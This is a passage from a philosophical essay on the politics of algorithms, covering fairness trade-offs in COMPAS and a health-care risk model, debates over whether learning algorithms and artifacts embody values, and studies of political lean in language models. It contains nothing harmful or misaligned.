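Somebody therefore has to choose which rates to equalise, and each choice moves the errors onto different people. Suppose the builders want a false positive rate of 5 percent in both groups, with 80 percent of the flags in each group correct. They would have to miss 40 of the 50 true cases in group A instead of 10. If they instead let the false positive rate in group B rise to 20 percent and still missed only 4 of its true cases, they would flag 16 people in that group by mistake instead of 4, and half of its flags would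 be wrong. The formula describes these trade-offs but gives no reason to prefer one. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

Her result weakens both sides' arguments about COMPAS. Unequal false positive rates do not by themselves show that Northpointe favoured white defendants, and equally reliable scores do not show that the system is fair. ProPublica's analysis used rearrests to measure reoffending. By that measure, the base rates in the data from Broward County, Florida, were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, part of that difference reflects police behaviour.

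The harm also depends on what people do with the score. A court can use a high score to detain a defendant or to offer help in avoiding another offence. False positives are the main worry when the score is used to detain people, but when it is used to offer help, as in the care-management programme, the people the model misses lose the most.

Human judgement does not necessarily correct a flawed score. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors made the final enrolment decisions, and 19.2 percent of the patients they enrolled were Black. A simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores gave 18.3 percent, which was not significantly different statistically. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 percent. Researchers can use records like these to study how people respond to a score, but not to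 determine what a high score should entitle anyone to.

### Are there values in the learning itself?

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (2024), the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues that even the learning itself, the step from data to a fitted model, involves more than mathematics. She sets aside biased data and commercial pressure, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer could build a value-free algorithm for use in the real world.

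Her argument starts from underdetermination, the fact that any finite set of data is compatible with more than one general conclusion. A straight line and a wavy curve can pass through the same ten points but give different values for an eleventh. A learning algorithm therefore needs assumptions that the data do not supply, such as a preference for simple patterns. On the traditional view, only "epistemic" values may guide the choice of these assumptions. These are values that serve the search for truth, such as accuracy, simplicity and consistency.

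Johnson draws on the philosopher Helen Longino to argue that nobody can cleanly separate scientific standards such as simplicity from social values. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. The researchers had simplified their work by treating male metabolism as the standard. Twenty years later, it emerged that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose, which left many women unfit to drive the next morning.

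The case shows that a simplifying assumption can harm the people it leaves out. It is weaker evidence that simplicity is itself a social value, because the assumption was also false, and separate data on women would have shown that it was false.

Johnson also uses the argument from inductive risk, which the philosopher Richard Rudner set out in 1953. Any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence may be wrong, so how much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. An accuracy of 75 percent could be acceptable in software that recognises human shapes to switch on office lights, but not to steer a car. Some philosophers reply that a scientist, or a model, can report a probability and leave the decision to others. Johnson answers that even if this works, most machine learning programs go on to classify people or things, so few would count as value-free. This answer is convincing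 for systems in use, but it places the values more in the decision to act on a prediction than in the learning.

In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Tom Sterkenburg calls some of the arguments from underdetermination "too quick". He distinguishes the learning algorithm, which turns data into a model, from the trained model itself. A learning algorithm needs assumptions, but they can be factual beliefs about the subject instead of values. For example, in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues built a neural network to read handwritten digits. They assumed that a visual feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in other parts. They had good reason to believe this, and the assumption made the network more accurate.

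Sterkenburg also points to mathematical reasons for choosing a learning method. If there are enough examples, they come independently from one unchanging source, and the range of candidate models is limited, the model that makes the fewest errors on the examples will probably be close to the best of the candidates. This guarantee is the same for digits and defendants, although its conditions may fit one better than the other. Even if David Hume was right that nobody can ultimately justify reasoning from past cases to new ones, it does not follow that ethical values must supply the justification.

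Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that value judgements are unavoidable in the design of learning algorithms, because theory leaves many details open. LeCun's group, for example, could not train their network by directly minimising the number of misread digits. Their method needed a smoother measure of error, so they used squared differences, which were convenient but not required by the search for truth. Sterkenburg also concedes that there is no sharp boundary between designing a learning algorithm and defining its task, since the choice of a loss function can belong to either.

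Sterkenburg's account of how values enter learning algorithms is more persuasive than Johnson's because it examines the decisions engineers make. But it gives limited support to the claim that these algorithms are political. Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical reasons such as computing convenience belong with ethical and social values, and a convenient measure of error need not give anyone power over anyone else. In the health-care experiment, the researchers kept the learning method fixed and nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group by changing the target. They did not test how much a different method would have mattered. Still, the target is probably the best place to start looking for the politics of that system.

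### Results that nobody intended

Obermeyer and colleagues found no plan to deprive Black patients of care. The algorithm's makers had excluded race and chosen to predict cost, a standard target in their industry, and the researchers wrote that such bias can arise from "reasonable choices". In this respect the case is closer to Winner's tomato harvester than to his bridges. The cost target favoured patients who were already getting more care, just as the harvester's price suited growers who already had large farms.

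New York's regulators did not need to prove a motive either. In a letter to UnitedHealth, they called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as quoted in FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. Intent still matters for deciding how much to blame the builders. Builders who have used cost as a stand-in for illness since 2019 have a weaker excuse than the original ones, because the effect is now well known.

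## Does the argument hold for systems that are trained rather than designed in detail?

The makers of the care-management algorithm chose what it should predict, but nobody at an AI company decides each sentence that a language model will write about a politician. A system that keeps learning after its release may also start to behave in ways its makers never saw. Some philosophers doubt that such systems can contain values at all. Others think they can, but disagree about where the values come from, where to look for them and how long they last.

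### Values in artifacts

The philosopher Joseph Pitt denies that even a bridge contains values. As Boaz Miller reconstructs his argument in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, if artifacts contain values in any sense that matters, people must be able to identify those values by examining the artifacts, and Pitt thinks they cannot. His example is Moses's overpasses. A blueprint gives the height of the overpass and the depth of the roadbed, but nothing on it marks the height as a human value and the depth as mere engineering. On the finished road, Pitt sees only bricks, stones and pavement. He asks of the values, "do they have colors? How much do they weigh?" He also argues that one object can mean different things to different people. Virginia Tech's football stadium may mean prestige to the university's president and a future career to a player, so it is unclear whose values it would contain.

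Miller replies that a value can be present without anybody noticing it. High bars that divide a city bench into seats stop homeless people from sleeping there, and most other people may never wonder what they are for. He also thinks investigators can often find such values, for example in design documents. The designers of a computer game that taught girls to program wrote down autonomy and gender equity as their guiding values. Miller compares the stadium to money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars only because people share the belief that it is, but one person's disagreement does not change its worth.

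Under Miller's test, an artifact embodies a value if it has a value-laden function, that function requires certain physical features, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Moses's bridges might fail this test, because low bridges were cheaper and the parkways banned buses anyway, though Miller assumes for the sake of argument that Winner's version is true. The care-management algorithm would probably fail too, since predicting cost had an ordinary business purpose. Miller offers the test only as a sufficient condition, so failing it does not make an artifact neutral. But the test is little help in judging harm that nobody planned.

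Pitt's demand is even harder to meet for a trained model, which may consist of billions of unlabelled numbers. It is also an odd demand, because a property can be measured without being traced to a particular part. Anyone can measure a car's fuel economy by driving it, for example, and researchers can likewise run a model on thousands of cases to see whom it favours.

On a stricter account, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel first developed with Peter Kroes, an artifact embodies a value if its designers built it to serve that value and proper use does serve it. A sea dike therefore embodies safety, but a bread knife does not embody killing just because people can kill with one. Van de Poel has extended this account to AI. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) warns that machine learning may change a system so that it "disembodies"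 the values its designers put there. Van de Poel proposes restricting how the system can adapt, or monitoring it and redesigning it when necessary.

Because van de Poel requires intention, his account fits badly with some of the cases that matter most in machine learning. He discusses a recommender system that regularly steers people into bubbles of like-minded opinion, though nobody designed it to. In his view, the system fails to embody a good value but does not embody a bad one, and its designers have a duty to correct the effect once it is known. That duty is sensible, but an account like this would not cover Winner's inaccessible buildings, which nobody designed to exclude anyone.

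In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2024) reject the idea that values can be embedded in code. They define values as what people consider important, and they do not see how a string of ones and zeros could hold that. In their view, people attribute values to a sociotechnical system, meaning the code together with the people, organisations and rules that make it work.

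Their best example comes from a 2019 study by Lambrecht and Tucker, who ran a deliberately gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs on a social network. The network showed it to fewer women than men. Each time a user loaded a page, the network's software auctioned the advertising space, taking into account advertisers' bids and how likely the user was to click. Companies with products to sell pay more to reach young women, so showing them the job advertisement cost more, which was enough to produce the gap without a rule about gender.

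Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that the bias was not in the code. That is fair, but the code did make advertisers compete for each user's attention mainly by price, whether they were offering a job or a lipstick. The network could have changed the software to hold a separate auction for job advertisements, which would have affected who heard about the jobs. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can solve some problems but insist that it must involve much more than new code.

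They also challenge van de Poel with the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose it embodies the value of defending Israeli lives, and Hamas then finds a tactic that gets rockets through. The code has not changed, so they ask whether it still embodies that value. Van de Poel can answer that it does, because he distinguishes the value a system embodies from the results people get in using it. A successful attack would not show that the system lacked the value.

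Both accounts fit Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. Internet trolls taught it racist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day. Johnson and Verdicchio attribute the racism to a system that included the trolls. Van de Poel could call it a failure to restrict how the bot adapted, but on either view Microsoft had decided to let strangers teach it.

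Johnson and Verdicchio allow that engineers may find it useful to attribute values to code, for example by saying that certain lines of the Iron Dome's software defend lives, but they think such talk misleads the public. Winner's claim about design can hold whether or not we attribute values to code, because the arrangement of the auction helped determine who saw the job advertisement.

### The political lean of language models

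If nobody specified a model's behaviour, it is less clear whose politics the behaviour expresses. Researchers have mostly studied this by measuring the opinions in a model's answers.

In *Amazing, They All Lean Left*, Neuman, Coleman and colleagues (2025) asked seven leading models to rank five moral principles. All seven put care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity, a ranking that psychologists associate with liberals. The models also completed twelve questionnaires on political ideology and estimated how a typical American adult would answer. Their own answers were more liberal than these estimates by an average of 13 percent of the scale. The difference was 34 percent for ChatGPT, but Google's Gemini had no measurable lean.

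Neuman and colleagues call the liberal lean an emergent property of training on "democratic, rights-focused discourse", and they reject the idea that it reflects programmers' personal preferences. But they also list human feedback and safety training among its causes, and companies control both. They compared a small Llama base model from Meta, which had only learned to continue text, with a version that Meta had fine-tuned, or trained further, to give helpful and acceptable answers. The fine-tuned version was 11 percent more liberal on average.

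That average depends heavily on one questionnaire, about sexism, in which the base model strongly agreed with every statement. A base model that gives the same answer to every item may just be repeating itself. Without that questionnaire, the difference falls to about 3 percent. On four of the twelve scales, the fine-tuned version was more conservative than the base model. The researchers also asked the seven models to estimate the effect of their own fine-tuning, and the average was again 11 percent. This agreement adds little, because the models have no record of how each stage of training affected them, as Neuman and colleagues acknowledge.

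For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model read each description and rated, on a five-point scale, what its writer probably thought of the person. The researchers labelled the figures by the causes they supported or opposed, and compared the average ratings. They avoided political questionnaires because small changes in wording can change a model's answers.

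Western models were relatively positive about figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The study, since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, also compared American models working in English with Chinese models working in Chinese. The American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the figures the Chinese models rated higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* that models from the same country also differed. Gemini favoured progressive values, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, tended towards conservative nationalism.

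These results show that models differ in ways that match their origins, but they do not show that the makers intended the differences. The same model gave different assessments in different languages, which its maker's views cannot easily explain. Chinese companies may also use more Chinese text in training. The best hint of intention comes from Teuken, a German model that its makers designed to reflect European values. Its assessments in French and Spanish were unusually progressive.

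Neuman and colleagues found no political lean in Gemini, while Buyl and colleagues found a strong one, which is a reason for caution about both studies. The two groups tested different versions of the model and also measured different things. A model may give moderate answers to a questionnaire and still describe progressive politicians more warmly.

The two explanations are compatible. A company can end up with a lean it never asked for because of the texts it collected and the instructions it gave the people who rated its model's answers. Neuman and colleagues go too far when they suggest that adding up human thought from left, right and middle produces this lean. As they admit, the training data are incomplete and unrepresentative, and somebody had to select them.

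Both studies measure opinions, not the arrangements of power and authority that Winner meant by politics. A widely used model with moderate opinions could give one company more power over what people read than a partisan model that hardly anyone used. To study politics in Winner's sense, researchers would need to find out who can change a model's answers, who depends on them and who can object. Tijl De Bie, who co-wrote the 19-model study, came closer to this subject when he spoke to Dolan. He said that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved", and suggested that regulators prevent AI monopolies instead of imposing a particular ideology on models.

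### Looking inside the algorithm

Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, think that how an algorithm works and what is politically at stake in it are different kinds of question, and that publishing the code answers only the first. They therefore think the many critics who call algorithms black boxes and want companies to open them are looking for politics in the wrong place. Longo and Kudina compare this to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's example of a category mistake, in which a visitor tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks to see the university.

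Longo and Kudina take their idea of politics from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, for whom political meaning arises when people see, discuss and judge a world they share. People can do this without access to the code. Uber drivers, for example, have worked out tactics for exploiting surge pricing. Their main example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them, correct the result and post it online. ChatGPT told one Reddit user that they were empathetic, thoughtful and occasionally self-critical, and the user joked that this was "basically everyone on Reddit".

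Longo and Kudina are right that disclosure does not guarantee understanding, and that people can contest a system they cannot inspect. But their examples involve results that users can see, and some harms are publicly debated only after someone has examined how the system works. A patient who missed out on a care programme could not have discovered from their own experience that white patients with the same score were healthier. Obermeyer and colleagues needed thousands of medical records to discover this, and they had to know what the model predicted.

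Longo and Coeckelbergh return to another essay by Winner, "Technologies as Forms of Life", whose title borrows a phrase from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Winner argued there that telephones, cars and computers become so much a part of ordinary life that people can scarcely imagine living without them. Longo and Coeckelbergh therefore ask how a technology changes the conditions for politics, as well as whom it helps or obstructs.

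They also use Arendt, who compared the world of made things to a table, which both connects and separates the people sitting around it. Moses's bridges could have lasting political effects because they stayed where they were. But TikTok's feed differs for each user and keeps changing in response to what that user does, so people have no stable object in common to argue about. Lee Koppelman could measure a bridge with a yardstick, and anyone who doubted him could measure it again. A user who complains about a feed may be unable to show anyone else the same one.

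Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, propose replacing "bias" with "positionality", a feminist term for the social position from which a person knows and speaks. Calling a system biased means that it departs from some standard. The law may supply a standard for lending decisions, but there is no obvious one for a conversation or a poem. They do not believe that a model is a person, but because people treat its output as speech, and often trust it too much, they think it is useful to ask where that speech comes from.

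One answer is that a model's position builds up in layers, from the texts in its training data through fine-tuning and the company's instructions to the conversation itself. This account separates the creators' position at each layer from the behaviour they intended and the behaviour that resulted. For example, the makers of C4, a large collection of web text, tried to filter out harmful content, but their filter also removed text in African-American English and writing about LGBTQ people.

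This is a good way to find out where a choice entered a model. It works less well as a replacement for "bias", because every model has a position, and knowing that does not show which positions are unjust. Someone wrongly refused by a lender needs a standard to appeal to. Murray-Rust and colleagues accept that standards work for decisions of this kind, so their proposal is most useful for chatbots and other systems that produce open-ended text.

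### Large models and central control

Gabriel and Ghazavi cite Harari's suggestion that AI's need for data and computing power favours centralised government. This is a version of Winner's claim that some technologies are inherently political. It is plausible, because few organisations can afford to train the largest models. But the need for a large, well-coordinated organisation applies within the technical system. As with a railway, it does not follow that the country needs a more centralised government.

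Models with downloadable weights weaken the argument further. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Meta, Mistral and Alibaba have all released such models. Neuman and colleagues could compare two versions of Llama because Meta had made both available. Users can also fine-tune these models, and the companies cannot easily take back the copies.

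However, downloading a model does not give anyone a say in how its maker trained it. Users inherit the maker's choice of texts, and they depend on the maker, or on another company with similar resources, for a better version. Some downloadable models are also far too large for an ordinary home computer. The Llama model in that comparison had 8 billion weights, but the largest one Buyl and colleagues tested had 405 billion. Downloadable weights do not necessarily spread power either, since a government could use them for surveillance without a company's permission.

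Smaller models give people more control over the training itself. Murray-Rust and colleagues mention Te Hiku Media, a Māori organisation in New Zealand that has built language models from data the community governs as its own treasure. AI as such therefore does not require central control. Training the largest models is currently strongly compatible with central control, in Winner's weaker sense, but that could change if training became much cheaper. Downloadable weights suit local control but do not guarantee it, much like the solar panels of the 1970s.

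### Retraining and early choices

Winner thought that early choices about a technology soon become hard to change. Miller similarly argues that values in artifacts matter because artifacts last, so the values can outlive the designers. Retraining seems to weaken both arguments, because a company can replace a model much more easily than a city can replace two hundred bridges.

But retraining a model on new data does not by itself change what it is trained to predict. If a hospital had retrained its care-management model every year on new records, the weights would have changed each time, but the model would still have predicted cost until somebody chose another target. The same may be true of a social media feed. Longo and Coeckelbergh emphasise that a feed constantly adjusts to its users, but its goal, such as keeping people on the site, can stay the same for years.

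Some parts of a system are also easier to change than others. Murray-Rust and colleagues note that collections of training text change slowly, fine-tuning changes faster, and a company can almost instantly rewrite the system prompt, its standing instructions to a model. Later changes do not always remove earlier behaviour. For example, a model's original persona may persist when users ask it to adopt another. Winner's point about timing therefore applies best to the training data and the target, especially once an industry has adopted the same target and built its contracts around it.

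The parts that are easy to change raise a different problem, closer to Joerges's view that power lies with whoever has authority over a thing. A company can rewrite a system prompt overnight, and since most companies keep these prompts secret, users may not know that anything has changed, whereas drivers would have noticed if Moses had lowered a bridge overnight.
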